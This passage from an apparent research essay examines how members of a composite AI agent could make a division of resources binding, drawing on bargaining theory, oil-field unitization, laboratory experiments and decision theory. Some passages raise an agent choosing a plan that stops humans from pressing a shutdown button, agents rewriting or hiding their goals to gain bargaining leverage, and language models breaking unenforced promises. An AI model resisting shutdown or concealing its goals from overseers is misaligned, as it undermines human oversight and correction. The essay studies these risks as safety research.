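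Petersen argues that an agent following the rule won't gradually come to behave as if its preferences were complete, provided it knows what choices it may face. He compares it to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule starts towards the hay, we can predict where it will stop, but its choice was still arbitrary. For agents that face choices they hadn't foreseen, he proves that no gaps in their preferences close if the choices involve only familiar options. If new options appear, some gaps may close, but others always remain.

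A commenter replied that this only moves the problem to the start, because the agent picks a plan and then acts as if it had complete preferences. If that plan involves stopping people from pressing the button, they have to live with it even though the agent might have picked another. This objection seems strong as a point about safety. It is weaker as a defence of Wentworth and Lorell's original claim, because an arbitrary choice among plans is not a contract that each member had a reason to sign.

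Researchers are still working on both the proposal and the problem. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines incomplete preferences with utilities in which some considerations outweigh any amount of others. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) questions how the problem is usually set up. An agent that cares about respecting human preferences is unlikely to be indifferent between obeying an order and trying to avoid it.

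None of these replies helps B much. Suppose the composite could stay at 5 units each, expand with 12 for A and 4 for B, or expand with 8 each. The Caprice Rule rules out staying at 5 each, because 8 each is better for both members. It doesn't rule out the 12 to 4 division, which is best for A. The rule prevents losses that both members would regret, but B could still end up with 4 units. To prevent that, B needs a settlement or a rule that protects B's payoff.

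Other commenters doubt that members will always manage to contract. A contract can cost more to draw up than it brings in, and the members may hide what they want. Some losses also can't be made up for later. If two castaways know that a rescue boat will have room for only one, neither may agree to a contract that could leave him behind, and they may fight over the place. A and B are better off than the castaways because they can divide their gain.

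### A lasting deal is worth holding out for

The existence proof allows B anything from 5 to 11 units, so the members still have to agree on a point in that range. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) shows why agreement can be harder when members care a lot about the future and expect the settlement to last.

Researchers on international cooperation had argued that patient states cooperate more easily because the threat of future retaliation deters cheating. Fearon accepts this but points out that states must first agree on which deal to enforce. In his model, two states choose between two deals. Each prefers a different one, though both would rather have either than none, and they hold out until one gives in. A patient state gains more from winning, since it will enjoy the better terms for a long time, and it minds waiting less.

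Suppose cooperation is worth 1 per year in total, and state 1 gets *x* of this under the deal it prefers and *y* under the other. Each year without a deal costs the two states *c*₁ and *c*₂, and they discount the future at a rate *r*. If neither gives in immediately, the expected delay is

(*x* − *y*) / (*r* × [1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)])

For example, if the winner gets everything, each state loses 5 for every year without a deal, and the discount rate is 10% a year, the states take an average of one year to agree. At a discount rate of 5%, they take an average of two years.

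The delay could be much longer for A and B, who lose only the gain itself by waiting. Suppose units yield a steady income and the members can divide the 16 units only 10 to 6 or 6 to 10. One of them then gets five sixths of the gain and the other gets one sixth. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the formula gives an expected delay of 20 years. If the two possible divisions were 9 to 7 and 7 to 9, the expected delay would be 5 years.

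Fearon acknowledges that real negotiators usually have more than two deals to choose from. If A and B can propose any division and each knows how much the other loses by waiting, standard models predict that they will agree at once, however patient they are. If they don't know this about each other, some models still predict quick agreement. In others, a tough negotiator has to wait a long time to prove that it is tough, and the less there is to lose by waiting, the longer it has to wait.

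Fearon also found that states agree sooner if the gains from a deal will soon run out. Central banks that want to prop up a currency for a few months have less reason to hold out than governments writing trade rules meant to last decades. A and B might therefore find it easier to settle one expansion at a time, or to agree only on B's minimum, than to fix their shares for good. If they do argue hard over permanent shares, that at least suggests they expect the settlement to hold, since neither would gain much by holding out for terms the other would ignore.

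## What oil fields, a union of states and laboratory groups show about settling early

Members that expect a settlement to last have reason to haggle over it, and haggling gets harder once each knows what it stands to lose. This suggests they should settle early. The best evidence on timing comes from oil companies, the early American states and students in laboratories. These are all people or organisations of people, so the evidence applies to composite agents only by analogy.

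### Why an oil field needs one operator

Under the American rule of capture, oil belongs to whoever brings it to the surface. Several firms usually hold leases over the same reservoir, and oil flows underground from one lease to the next, so each firm drills fast to get the oil before its neighbours do. In *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation*, Libecap and Wiggins (1985) describe how this damages the reservoir. In many fields, dissolved gas keeps the oil thin and helps push it up the wells. If too many wells lower the pressure, the gas comes out of the oil and escapes first. The remaining oil thickens, some of it stays trapped for good, and the firms have to pump out the rest at much greater cost.

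The remedy is unitization, in which one firm runs the whole field and all the owners share the net revenue. The operator then has no neighbour to race against. In the 1940s the trade journal *Oil Weekly* estimated that early unitization of fields with dissolved gas would recover two to five times as much oil as unrestrained drilling. Partial agreements help less. On the Slaughter field in west Texas, the owners ended up with 28 separately run areas and sank 427 wells along the boundaries, at a cost of about $156 million, to keep oil from crossing them.

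The owners are in much the same position as A and B, and each one's status quo payoff is what it would earn by drilling for itself. Unlike A and B, though, they fix their shares when they sign. Once the operator has closed some wells and converted others to inject water or gas, nobody can tell which lease a barrel came from, and Libecap and Wiggins found no units that later re-estimated what each lease had been worth. So the owners try to settle the division first, which would help A and B, but they often fail.

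### Why the owners quarrel

Before anyone drills, one acre looks much like another, and the owners can share the oil by acreage. Each new well reveals something about the rock around it, mostly to the firm that drilled it. Engineers must estimate what lies between the wells, and different methods can give very different answers. On the Prentice field in west Texas, estimates of the rock's porosity differed by 60 to 100 percent, which helped delay agreement for nine years.

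A firm has reason to hold out if its own records suggest that the others undervalue its lease, and reason to sign if they suggest that the others overvalue it. This problem of hidden values, described earlier, is worst for the most productive leases, whose future value is hardest to estimate. Large firms mind less because they tend to make up a loss on one lease with a gain on another, which a small firm with a single good lease cannot do.

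Small firms also had a simpler reason to refuse. Regulators in Texas and Oklahoma let them drill more wells and pump more oil per acre than their larger neighbours. In the Texas town of Kilgore, 27 producing wells stood on a single acre. Small firms could drain oil from under other people's land, and sharing by acreage would have ended that. For example, a firm with 2% of the acreage that pumped 6% of the oil would lose from such sharing unless unitization tripled the field's net revenue. Everyone could see why such a firm's status quo payoff was high, so its veto did not depend on hidden information.

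### Three sets of rules

Libecap and Wiggins compared Wyoming, where most of the land is federal, with Oklahoma and Texas.

| | Wyoming (federal land) | Oklahoma | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| When owners settled shares | During exploration | After development | After development |
| Who had to agree | A majority | 63% of owners, by acreage | Everyone |
| Share of output from fully unified fields, 1948 | 58% | 9% | 0% |
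| Share of output from fully unified fields, 1975 | 82% | 38% | 20% |

On federal land, firms usually form a unit within six months of identifying a promising rock formation. They agree to share output by acreage, but land counts only once drilling has proved that it holds enough oil. If a firm thinks the operator is neglecting its land, it can drill there itself. If it finds oil, it gets a share of the output, and the unit repays it a multiple of its drilling costs. The firms therefore agree on a rule for setting the percentages later, which keeps owners of rich land from having to subsidise barren land.

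The comparison for 1975 is fairer than the one for 1948, which exaggerates the effect of these rules. Texas antitrust law made unitization effectively illegal until 1949, and Oklahoma required 85% of owners to agree until it lowered the threshold in 1951.

Libecap and Wiggins also adjusted for the average size of each state's fields and for how much of its oil was already gone, since owners have less to argue about when a field is nearly empty. They estimated that Wyoming's rules put 59 percentage points more of its output into fully unified fields in 1975 than Texas's rules would have. At average values for 1948 to 1975, the difference was 58 points. For Oklahoma, the estimates were 14 points in 1975 and 37 points at average values. The 37-point estimate is questionable because the actual gap between Oklahoma and Texas never exceeded 24 points in those years. It must depend heavily on the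 adjustments, and 14 points is probably more reliable.

Another of their results fits the difference in voting rules. Each extra percentage point of depletion was associated with an extra 0.64 points of unified output in Texas and about 1.55 points in Oklahoma. The Oklahoma figure was presumably larger because a unit there could go ahead while some owners still had plenty of oil left to protect.

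### Was it the timing?

Oklahoma and Texas both made owners wait until a field was developed to form a unit, so the difference in their results mostly reflects the voting rule. In a sample of 261 Oklahoma units, 134 went ahead with less than full agreement. Dissenters could have blocked all 134 under Texas's unanimity rule. Texas owners usually ended up with a partial unit that left out whoever refused to join.

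But compulsion does little to reassure a member like B, because a majority can impose a formula that leaves a small owner with less than it had before.

The gap between Wyoming and Oklahoma, which was 44 points in 1975, is more useful for judging the effect of timing because neither state required unanimity. But besides letting owners settle early, the federal government extended their leases for the life of the unit and lifted its cap on how much land one firm could lease in a state. It also supervised the units closely and had a stake in their success, since it earned royalties as the landowner. Federal leases were larger too, which left fewer small firms to object. With only three states to compare, no statistical adjustment can separate all of these effects.

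The strongest evidence for timing comes from older fields on federal land, which firms had developed before they tried to unitize them. Negotiations there dragged on and often failed, as in Oklahoma and Texas, even though the exemption from the acreage cap still applied. Salt Creek, the largest field in Wyoming, was discovered in 1917 but did not become a unit until 1939. Congress made no provision for unitization until 1930, which explains part of that delay. Libecap and Wiggins also do not count how often talks on older fields failed. Still, if the other inducements alone were enough, they should have worked on these fields too.

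Libecap and Wiggins argue that the small firms that resisted private agreements also shaped the rules, by fighting any law that would have forced them to join. Texas had more of these firms, and they prevented the state from adopting a compulsory law for the whole period. *Land Tenure Patterns and Unitization* attributes the difference to mineral ownership, which was much more fragmented in Oklahoma, so the state needed stronger measures. The two explanations may be compatible, since one is about the firms that produced the oil and the other is about the owners of the mineral rights. If Oklahoma did start with more fragmented ownership, its lead over Texas is more impressive.

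If the members of a composite agent wait until they know who would lose from a settlement, those who would lose may block both the settlement and any change to the voting rule, as in the political story.

### Bad shares at Prudhoe Bay

Trouble continues after a settlement if the shares give members reason to work against each other. The Prudhoe Bay oil field in Alaska, discovered in 1968, has a large pocket of gas above its oil. BP's leases lay mostly over the oil, and Exxon's and ARCO's mostly over the gas. With no pipeline to carry the gas to market, nobody knew what it was worth. After eight years of talks, the companies gave up on a single set of shares and agreed on two.

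| | Share of the oil area | Share of the gas area |
|---|---|---|
| BP | 51% | 14% |
| Exxon | 22% | 42% |
| ARCO | 22% | 42% |
| Others | 5% | 2% |

Each company paid the same share of an area's costs as it received of the output. But the two areas belonged to one reservoir, and pumping gas back into it would force out more oil. Suppose a plan would earn an extra 3 units from the gas area by giving up 4 units from the oil area. The field as a whole would lose 1 unit. ARCO and Exxon would each gain 42% of 3 and lose 22% of 4, leaving each 0.38 ahead. BP would lose 1.62. If each company had held the same share of the gas area as of the oil area, all would have opposed the plan.

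The dispute was over liquids extracted from the gas. ARCO and Exxon wanted to blend them with the oil and sell them, while BP wanted to use the gas to make a fluid that would flush out more oil. In February 1995 ARCO, which ran the eastern half of the field, began sending more of the liquids down the pipeline. BP, which ran the western half, cut its own shipments by the same amount. ARCO raised its shipments again, and BP again offset the increase. BP then asked a court for permission to build a separate pipeline solely to keep its oil away from ARCO's liquids. BP estimated that ARCO's plan would have reduced the field's output by 60 to 80 million barrels, but its partners disputed this.

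Most owners avoid this problem. In 47 of 60 unit agreements from the United States and Canada, each owner's share of costs equaled its share of output across the whole field at any given time. Nearly all the exceptions covered fields like Prudhoe Bay. Of the 14 agreements that split a field into oil and gas areas, only one kept the two shares equal.

Shares that change over time seem to cause less trouble than shares that differ between parts of a field. Nineteen of the 60 agreements used one set of shares while natural pressure lasted and another once the operator had to inject water or gas. Owners who would do better in the second phase might want to rush into it. But 18 of the 19 agreements fixed a trigger in advance, such as a certain ratio of gas to oil, and an owner who slowed production in the first phase would only postpone the switch. For A and B, this suggests that each party's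 share should be the same across everything the composite acquires. If the shares have to change later, A and B should agree beforehand on a measurable event that will trigger the change.

### Maryland and the western lands

In November 1777, during the war of independence, the Continental Congress approved the Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States. The Articles would take effect only when all thirteen states had ratified them. By early 1779 twelve had agreed, but Maryland held out over a division whose effects it could foresee quite clearly.

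Virginia and several other states claimed vast lands to the west, largely on the basis of colonial charters. Maryland had fixed borders and no such claims. The Articles protected the claims by providing that no state would lose territory for the benefit of the United States. In December 1778 Maryland's legislature warned its delegates that Virginia could fill its treasury and cut its taxes by selling a small part of its western land. It feared that cheap land and low taxes next door would then draw people away from Maryland and reduce its wealth and standing in the union. The legislature argued that land won by the efforts of all thirteen states should belong to all of them.

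This is close to B's complaint. The states were fighting together for something that would enrich them as a group, but Maryland expected the proceeds to go to a neighbour, which would then be stronger. Waiting also did Maryland little harm, because Congress was already running the war without the Articles.

The deadlock ended after the states with claims began to give them up. New York offered its claims in 1780. Congress urged the others to follow, promising to use the land for the common benefit and to form new states from it. In January 1781 Virginia offered its land northwest of the Ohio River. Maryland's legislature voted to ratify about a month later, and the Articles took effect on March 1.

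Maryland's motives were mixed. Some of its leading politicians had money in companies that had bought western land from Native Americans, and Virginia refused to recognise those purchases. These investments can't be the whole explanation, because Virginia's offer would have cancelled the purchases and Maryland ratified anyway. The war also pushed Maryland towards signing. British ships were raiding the Chesapeake, and when Maryland asked the French envoy for naval help, he pressed it to ratify. So the land settlement may not have been enough by itself to secure ratification.

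Maryland also signed before the settlement was complete. Virginia and Congress did not finish the transfer until 1784, so for three years Maryland had only an offer to rely on. Still, its veto had won it a concession that every other state had refused it in 1777.

### Promises that bind some of the time

Oil fields and states differ from one another in many ways at once. Experimenters can change one thing and hold the rest fixed.

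In *Imperfect Information, Multilateral Bargaining, and Unitization*, Wiggins, Hackett and Battalio (1991) had people bargain with imperfect information under conditions modelled on an oil field. They concluded that imperfect information affects both whether people agree and which sharing rule they adopt. This fits earlier experiments by Alvin Roth and his colleagues, in which pairs of people divided the chances of winning a prize. When each person knew only their own prize, pairs tended to divide the chances equally. When both people knew the prizes were unequal, they moved towards equal expected winnings, which gave them two rival ideas of a fair split to argue over. More information can therefore make agreement harder even when nobody is hiding anything.

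In *The Political Coase Theorem*, Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas (2014) tested how binding a promise must be to help. They simplified Acemoglu's model of a ruler who can't commit to low taxes and had 160 students in Argentina play it as a game. The instructions used neutral words, so the students didn't know they were playing rulers and citizens.

The citizen chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1, which produces an income of 1/2 + 2*e* and leaves leisure worth (1 − *e*²)/2 to the citizen. Together, the two players get 1 point with no effort and 2.5 with full effort. The ruler can tax away the whole income, in which case the citizen does best by not working. Before the citizen chooses, the ruler promises a tax, and chance later determines whether the promise binds. Alternatively, the ruler can give up the power to tax in return for a payment promised by the citizen.

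Each pair played under one of four conditions, with 80 paid games in each.

| Whose promises bind | Predicted total | Actual total | Rulers who gave up power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 1.00 | 1.51 | 8 of 80 |
| The ruler's, 25% of the time | 1.88 | 1.53 | 3 of 80 |
| The ruler's, 75% of the time | 2.50 | 1.96 | 2 of 80 |
| The citizen's, always | 2.50 | 2.01 | 41 of 80 |

Commitment helped, as the theory predicts, but when no promises were binding, people cooperated much more than purely selfish players would have. Citizens worked a little even though they had no protection. The few rulers who trusted them with power received 0.59 points on average, although the citizens could have kept everything. Rulers who kept their power did better, averaging 0.98 points.

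A 25% chance that the ruler's promise would bind made no significant difference, although theory predicted that it would nearly double the total. Rulers promised taxes that were slightly too high, and citizens worked less than they should have even at those rates. In the earlier example of trading vetoes, a 25% chance of an even split was just enough for B to accept the expansion. This evidence suggests that people would want a much higher chance. Galiani and colleagues suggest that small improvements in commitment may achieve little, which would make it harder for members to build up trust in small steps.

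In the last condition, which is the most relevant to a veto, the citizen's promise was always binding, so a ruler could safely give up power for a large enough offer. When rulers did so, the total reached 2.48, almost the maximum. But nearly half of them refused. The offers they refused averaged 0.74 points, while those that other rulers accepted averaged 1.19. Rulers who kept their power ended up with about 1.02, so the typical refused offer was worth less than keeping power. Most of these refusals look like B's comparison of 4 units with 5.

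The theory predicted that an offer of 0.5 would be enough, assuming that a ruler who kept power would face a citizen who did no work. Citizens cooperated more than that, so rulers gained more from the status quo and needed a larger offer before they would agree to change it. Members that already do fairly well without a settlement may therefore need a more generous one.

### Committing to partners before dividing

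The evidence from oil fields supports settling the division before anyone has much at stake. In *Commitment timing in coalitional bargaining*, Kamm and Siegenthaler (2022) tested roughly the opposite order, letting people commit to working together before they had agreed on any division.

In one experiment, 432 students in Spain divided 100 points by majority vote, ten times each. The students belonged to parties of one, two or three members, and each party had one vote per member. One member bargained for each party and had to share its points equally with the others.

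In some groups, the parties had one, two and two votes. Any two formed a majority, so the small party was as useful a partner as either of the large ones. Standard theory therefore predicts that two parties that agree will take 50 points each. If they divided the points by votes instead, the small party would get 33 and a large partner 67, so every person in the coalition would get the same amount. Other groups had four parties, with one, one, two and three votes.

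In all the groups, parties spent the first minute proposing ways to divide the points, and they could accept a proposal only after that minute. The treatments differed in whether and when parties could also commit to a coalition without saying how they would divide the points. In one treatment they never could, in another they could only after the first minute, and in a third they could from the start. Parties that committed then bargained only with each other, while the rest watched.

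When parties could commit early, they committed to a coalition in 88% of negotiations, though not always in the first minute. The share rose from a third in the first round to all negotiations by the seventh. The final division was typically within 2.3 points of a division based on votes. In the other two treatments, the typical distance was 9.0 and 8.1 points, and bargaining power depended more on how useful a party was as a partner. Allowing commitment only after the first minute changed very little, and parties committed in only 24% of those negotiations.

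Some results went against the theory. Votes should have mattered in the first two treatments only by making a party more useful, but they had a clear influence of their own. In about a fifth of the negotiations in those treatments, every party also got something, although a majority could have kept everything for itself.

Small parties that committed early accepted less, apparently to avoid being left out. On average, they got 7.6 points more than they could have expected from waiting, counting the times when waiting would have left them with nothing. Small parties that waited and got into the winning coalition received 12.5 points more than that expectation.

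The experiment does not show that members should commit to an expansion first and divide the proceeds afterwards. The students were dividing a fixed number of points, and committing to a coalition made nobody in it stronger. Each coalition also had only as many parties as it needed for a majority, so any partner could still reject a division it disliked. B loses that protection when it votes for the expansion. If neither member could use the 16 units until both had agreed how to divide them, B would be much closer to the position of a committed party in the experiment and would have less need to settle the split beforehand.

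## What would make a settlement binding inside one agent

Oil companies that sign a unit agreement can sue each other to enforce it, and students in a laboratory can rely on the experimenter to carry out a binding promise. The members of a single agent have no outside enforcer, so if A and B agree on 8 units each, something inside the composite has to make the agreement hold after A becomes stronger.

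### Ngo's question

In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo assumes that the goals inside an agent try to preserve themselves. One goal is to make the collection simpler and more coherent, and the others bargain with it over how much they must change. He compares such an agent to the United States, which began as a coalition of states and has balanced their rights against central power ever since.

This account depends on members' ability to make binding agreements, and Ngo asks what could bind them without an outside enforcer. Later versions of an agent may be under great pressure to break their predecessors' promises, especially if the predecessors were badly mistaken and the promises have become burdensome. The predecessors will usually have been too simple to predict whether their successors would keep those promises.

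Ngo calls the theory speculative. He finds it plausible that something as broad as a worldview could understand its situation well enough to bargain, but less plausible that smaller parts of a mind could. A and B are assumed to have this ability.

### Four requirements

Ngo doesn't draw up a list of conditions, but his worries and the earlier examples suggest four.

B must be able to inspect what A does with the common stock. Suppose A could secretly take 4 units on top of its 8. If B catches it, A has to return the 4 units and pay a fine, which can't exceed the 8 units A has left. An A that values units linearly will stay honest only if B has at least a one in three chance of catching it. At exactly one in three, the one-third chance of losing 8 units offsets the two-thirds chance of gaining 4.

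An enforcer also has to collect the fine, and the members need joint control of it, because if A controlled it alone, A could excuse itself from paying. Ngo makes a similar point about two people who merge their affairs, as in a marriage. It might be most efficient for one of them to decide everything while giving weight to the other's interests, but that person would have no reason to keep giving them weight. Ngo expects each to keep some power even when this is wasteful, much as countries accept the inefficiency of democratic competition.

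The terms must also survive growth, changes that members make to themselves, and changes in the concepts the terms use. Ngo imagines a medieval believer whose highest goal is for his soul to go to heaven rather than hell. If he learns that souls, heaven and hell don't exist, he can drop the goal or adapt it, perhaps into avoiding torture while alive. If he could do neither, he would have to live by increasingly convoluted guesses about what would matter if God did exist. A settlement that promises B half of the composite's computing time could become just as awkward if memory later turned out to be the scarce resource.

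Durable terms will sometimes be wrong, so the members need a way to revise them without coercion. A revision is uncoerced only if B could refuse it and still keep its 8 units. B's consent alone isn't enough, because B might accept 5 units if A threatened to leave it with 4. Ngo sees a related problem when an agent reorganises its members from the top down, because they can't easily trust that the new arrangement will serve them. He suggests they might more readily trust a series of small, local changes.

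### Writing the division into the decision procedure

The most direct way to bind A is to build the division into the composite's decision procedure, which would credit half to each member whenever the composite released resources.

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, tested something similar on software agents that learn by trial and error to maximise a reward. One agent proposes a contract that transfers reward between agents when specified events occur, and any other agent can veto it. Once everyone accepts, the agents can still act as they like, but the transfers happen automatically. The contract changes what each agent is trying to maximise, so no agent can break it.

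Their simplest example is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players lose 1 point each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other loses 3. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If they sign a contract under which a defector pays the other player 1.5 points, a lone defector loses 1.5, and so does the player who cooperated. Each player then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

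Christoffersen and colleagues proved that rational agents always maximise their combined reward if they can observe everything and have a rich enough set of contracts. But the agent that makes the proposal takes the entire gain, because the others will accept terms that leave them no better off than before. In the running example, A would propose 11 units for itself and 5 for B. If both members could make proposals, they might waste resources trying to improve what each would get by rejecting the other's offer.

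In the experiments, groups of two, four or eight agents played five games. In one, agents eat apples that grow only if somebody cleans a nearby river, and cleaning earns nothing. A contract in this game makes the others pay an agent for each piece of waste it removes. Groups with contracts generally did much better than groups whose agents learned separately or could only make gifts. In the harder games, standard training often led to poor contracts, so the researchers first trained the agents to act under random contracts and then to propose and accept contracts. With this method, agents in the harder games nearly always did at least as well as a single controller trained to run the whole group.

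The researchers had to design the possible contracts for each game by hand, which probably made success much easier. When another team ran the same training method on a Prisoner's Dilemma without terms tailored to the game, the agents settled on mutual defection.

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) presents a procedure that binds actions without changing rewards. In each round of what the paper calls a Markov Commitment Game, every agent proposes an action, sees the other proposals, and decides whether to commit to the joint plan. The environment enforces the plan only if every agent commits; otherwise, they all choose their actions independently.

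During training, each agent considers how its proposals affect the others' willingness to commit. In one version, training also penalises proposals that would leave any agent worse off than if it acted independently. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents learned to propose cooperation and commit to it almost every time, but they defected whenever the joint commitment failed. They also learned to reject a plan in which they would cooperate while the other defected. In a game where up to ten players decide whether to contribute to a common fund, they accepted more than 99% of joint plans.

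Another of their games comes closer to B's problem. In each round, one player can gain 2 points only if the other loses 1, so no plan for a single round benefits both. Over two rounds, they can take turns and each gain 1 point. But the player who gains first would do better to break the deal in the second round, so the other will agree only if the commitment covers both rounds. When Zhu and colleagues let agents commit to several rounds at once, the agents learned to take turns.

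In all these games, software that no player can alter enforces the agreement. The researchers have assumed joint control of the enforcer, which is the hardest thing for A and B to arrange.

### When language models write the terms

Language models can negotiate contracts in ordinary words, so researchers don't have to supply a list of terms. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had pairs of identical models cross a board of red and blue squares. To enter a square, a player gives up a chip of that square's colour, but one player starts with red chips and the other with blue. Each player that reaches the goal earns 20 points plus 5 for every chip it has left.

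The models could promise to pay for each other's moves. Without enforcement, they failed to keep an average of 32% of these promises, ranging from 1% to 94% across models. When they could first agree on a contract that a program carried out, their total score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum.

On boards where one player could reach the goal alone and the other needed help, coded contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68% and made no significant difference to the stronger player's. This is encouraging for a member in B's position, but it means the stronger player had little reason to sign. A does have a reason to sign, because without B's vote it stays at 5 units.

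How the players recorded their terms mattered a great deal. In another version, they kept the agreement as a conversation, and a separate model judged whether each move fell under it. On boards where neither player could finish alone, both reached the goal in 46% of games with a conversational agreement, compared with 61% without any contract and 79% with a coded one. The judge was highly accurate, but players with a conversational agreement often treated it as sufficient and turned down further trades that they needed. Coded contracts are the easiest to enforce but may be the least durable, since Wyse and colleagues warn that they may do worse when the parties can't foresee every outcome.

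Methods other than contracts can also support cooperation. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods using six models and four games in which each player has an incentive to exploit the others. It scored the results from 0% (everyone defects) to 100% (everyone cooperates).

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Players see new partners' recent records | 32% |
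| Players also see the records of those partners' past partners | 23% |
| The same players meet repeatedly | 59% |
| Players can hand their decisions to a mediator with a public plan | 70% |
| Players can sign contracts that transfer points | 80% |

In theory, all of these methods except the simpler kind of record can support full cooperation. Repeated play, mediators and contracts came within 1% of full cooperation when the researchers simulated a population in which more successful models gradually displaced the others. Seeing a partner's record was still much less effective than it should be in theory, which matters for members that hope to rely on trust.

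### Building a successor together

A and B could remove the danger of a stronger A by merging into one agent. In a proposal called secure joint construction, two agents together monitor the building of a new one, check that it runs the program they agreed on, then give it all their resources and shut down. If the program divides the proceeds equally, the strength A would have gained later belongs to the successor, and no separate A remains to misuse it. The mediator in the experiments is roughly similar, because everyone can read its plan before deciding whether to use it.

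Ngo objects that this works only if the members' goals are recorded in a form that others can read. If A is a neural network that nobody can interpret, B can watch every step of the construction and still not know what it helped build. He thinks a merger depends more on readable goals than on whether each party neatly maximises a utility function. Companies merge fairly easily because shareholder value is a simple goal. Royal marriages could unite countries because each country's messy interests had in effect been reduced to those of its royal family.

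This puts pressure on members with complicated goals. B might simplify its goals to be an easier partner, and so give up things it cared about but had not yet fully understood.

Ngo's other objection is that members may change their goals to get better terms. Suppose A says it deserves more cake because going without makes it very angry. The claim may start as a lie, but A could then turn itself into an agent that does get angry, and joint construction would prove that the claim was now true.

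The same trick works in the running example. As noted earlier, under Nash bargaining with equal bargaining power, where neither member gets anything if they fail to agree, a member with square-root utility gets only about 5.3 of the 16 units if the other's utility is linear. So if both start with square-root utility, A can raise its share from 8 units to about 10.7 by making its utility linear before the merger. If B does the same, each gets 8 units again, so both have changed their goals without gaining anything.

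Defenders of joint construction reply that the members could bargain based on their original goals, which they might recover from historical records. Ngo doubts this, because agents get better at hiding their goals as others get better at detecting them, and a sincere change of heart can look just like better concealment. Another reply is that agents might develop a way to open themselves to inspection, provided the other side does too.

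A simpler defence is to settle the division in units of resources. If the successor must credit 8 units to each side's projects, however the members feel about them, A gains nothing by making itself angrier or less averse to risk. The settlement may not last, though, because someone must decide what counts as a unit when the composite finds new kinds of resources.

### Keeping faith with earlier selves

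Ngo tentatively suggests that self-trust could make a settlement binding. An agent that breaks its past self's promises has little reason to expect its future self to keep the ones it makes today. Every version of the agent gains if all of them keep their word, so many agents might converge on doing so without outside enforcement. Keeping old promises may also require little sacrifice, because a later self usually has far more resources. Ngo tries to respect the wishes of his younger selves for this reason.

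The argument is strongest when A expects to need protection itself one day. Suppose that in each period the stronger member can take 12 units and leave 4, and that one broken promise ends all trust. A values units linearly and gives each period 90% of the weight it gives the one before. A then does better by keeping an even split only if it expects to be the weaker member in at least 56% of later periods. If it expects to remain the stronger member, it has no selfish reason to keep the even split.

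A might have a wider reason to keep its word to B. If breaking it made A's later selves less likely to carry out A's own long-term plans, A could easily lose more than 4 units a period. But A could treat promises to itself differently from promises to B, just as a person can be strict about a savings plan and careless about debts to a neighbour.

Reputation worked poorly in the experiments, which gives some further reason for doubt. A later self resembles a new partner who can read the record but will never meet the earlier selves again. Tewolde and colleagues' models cooperated less with new partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. The parallel is loose because these were separate models and not versions of one agent, but they rewarded good conduct much less than self-trust would require.

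### Keeping to the policy that was best beforehand

Updateless decision theory gives A a different reason to keep its promise. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned how things turned out. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $1,000, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $450 on average. An updateless agent therefore pays when it sees heads, whereas an ordinary agent keeps its $100 unless it has already bound itself to pay.

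A is in a similar position if B can predict what A will do. If A's policy is to keep the promise, B votes for the expansion and A gets 8 units. If A's policy is to break it, B vetoes and A gets 5. If B is equally accurate about both policies, A does better by keeping the promise when B is right more than 70% of the time. Below 70%, A does better by planning to break the promise and hoping that B votes for the expansion anyway, which would give A 12. A predecessor too simple to predict its successor, as in Ngo's account, might well fall short of 70%.

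Updatelessness is also risky, because the policy that looked best beforehand may ignore one member completely. In *Geometric UDT*, Demski describes a machine that considers it equally likely that people value puppies or rainbows. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. The machine will learn which they value within three seconds of starting up.

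In the simple version, only what the machine actually makes matters, while in the other version, what it would have made if the other values had been correct matters too. People who love puppies would then want puppies even in the imagined world where people love rainbows.

| Policy | Average value, simple version | Average value, if both worlds count |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
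| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what people value | 95 | 95 |
| Make what people don't value | 0 | 95 |

An updateless machine acts sensibly in the simple version. If both worlds count, it always makes rainbows, even after learning that people wanted puppies.

Demski's remedy treats the two possibilities as parties to a negotiation. Each can fall back on what it would get from an ordinary machine that learns what people value and acts on it. When both worlds count, this fallback is worth 100 if people value rainbows and 90 if they value puppies. The updateless machine chooses the policy with the highest product of gains over these amounts, as in Nash bargaining. In this example, more rainbows always mean fewer puppies, so no trade helps both and the machine makes whichever one people value.

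Some readers objected that if people care equally about both worlds, always making rainbows is correct because rainbows are worth more. Demski answered that this policy would be a catastrophe if people's true values turned out to favour puppies. The objection has less force against a composite agent, because B is an actual member with a vote rather than a guess that might be false.

Suppose A and B adopt Demski's rule and use their original 5 units each as the fallback. The product of their gains is highest, at 3 × 3 = 9, when each gets 8 units. An updateless composite would keep to that division after A grew stronger, so fixing the fallback before the expansion protects B. If the composite recalculated later, when A could insist on 12 units and leave B with 4, those amounts would become the new fallback. There would then be no gain left to share, and A would keep its 12.

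The rule has to exclude any policy that leaves a member below its fallback because, as one commenter noticed, two losses also multiply to a positive number. Leaving each member with 1 unit would give a product of (−4) × (−4) = 16, which is higher than 9. Demski also points out that if two members want exactly opposite things, one can gain only when the other loses. The product is then zero at best, so the rule scores an improvement for everyone else the same as no improvement.

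### Why updatelessness may not be enough

Sceptics who have worked on these theories see a trade-off between learning and keeping commitments. An agent that never acts on new information can't be talked out of its promises, even when it would be better to correct them. Its initial beliefs will leave out much, particularly about how other intelligent agents behave. It could act on only some kinds of information, but it would need good judgement to know which kinds were safe, and it would have to decide before it had learned much. The sceptics therefore doubt that even very advanced agents will all settle on the same degree of updatelessness.

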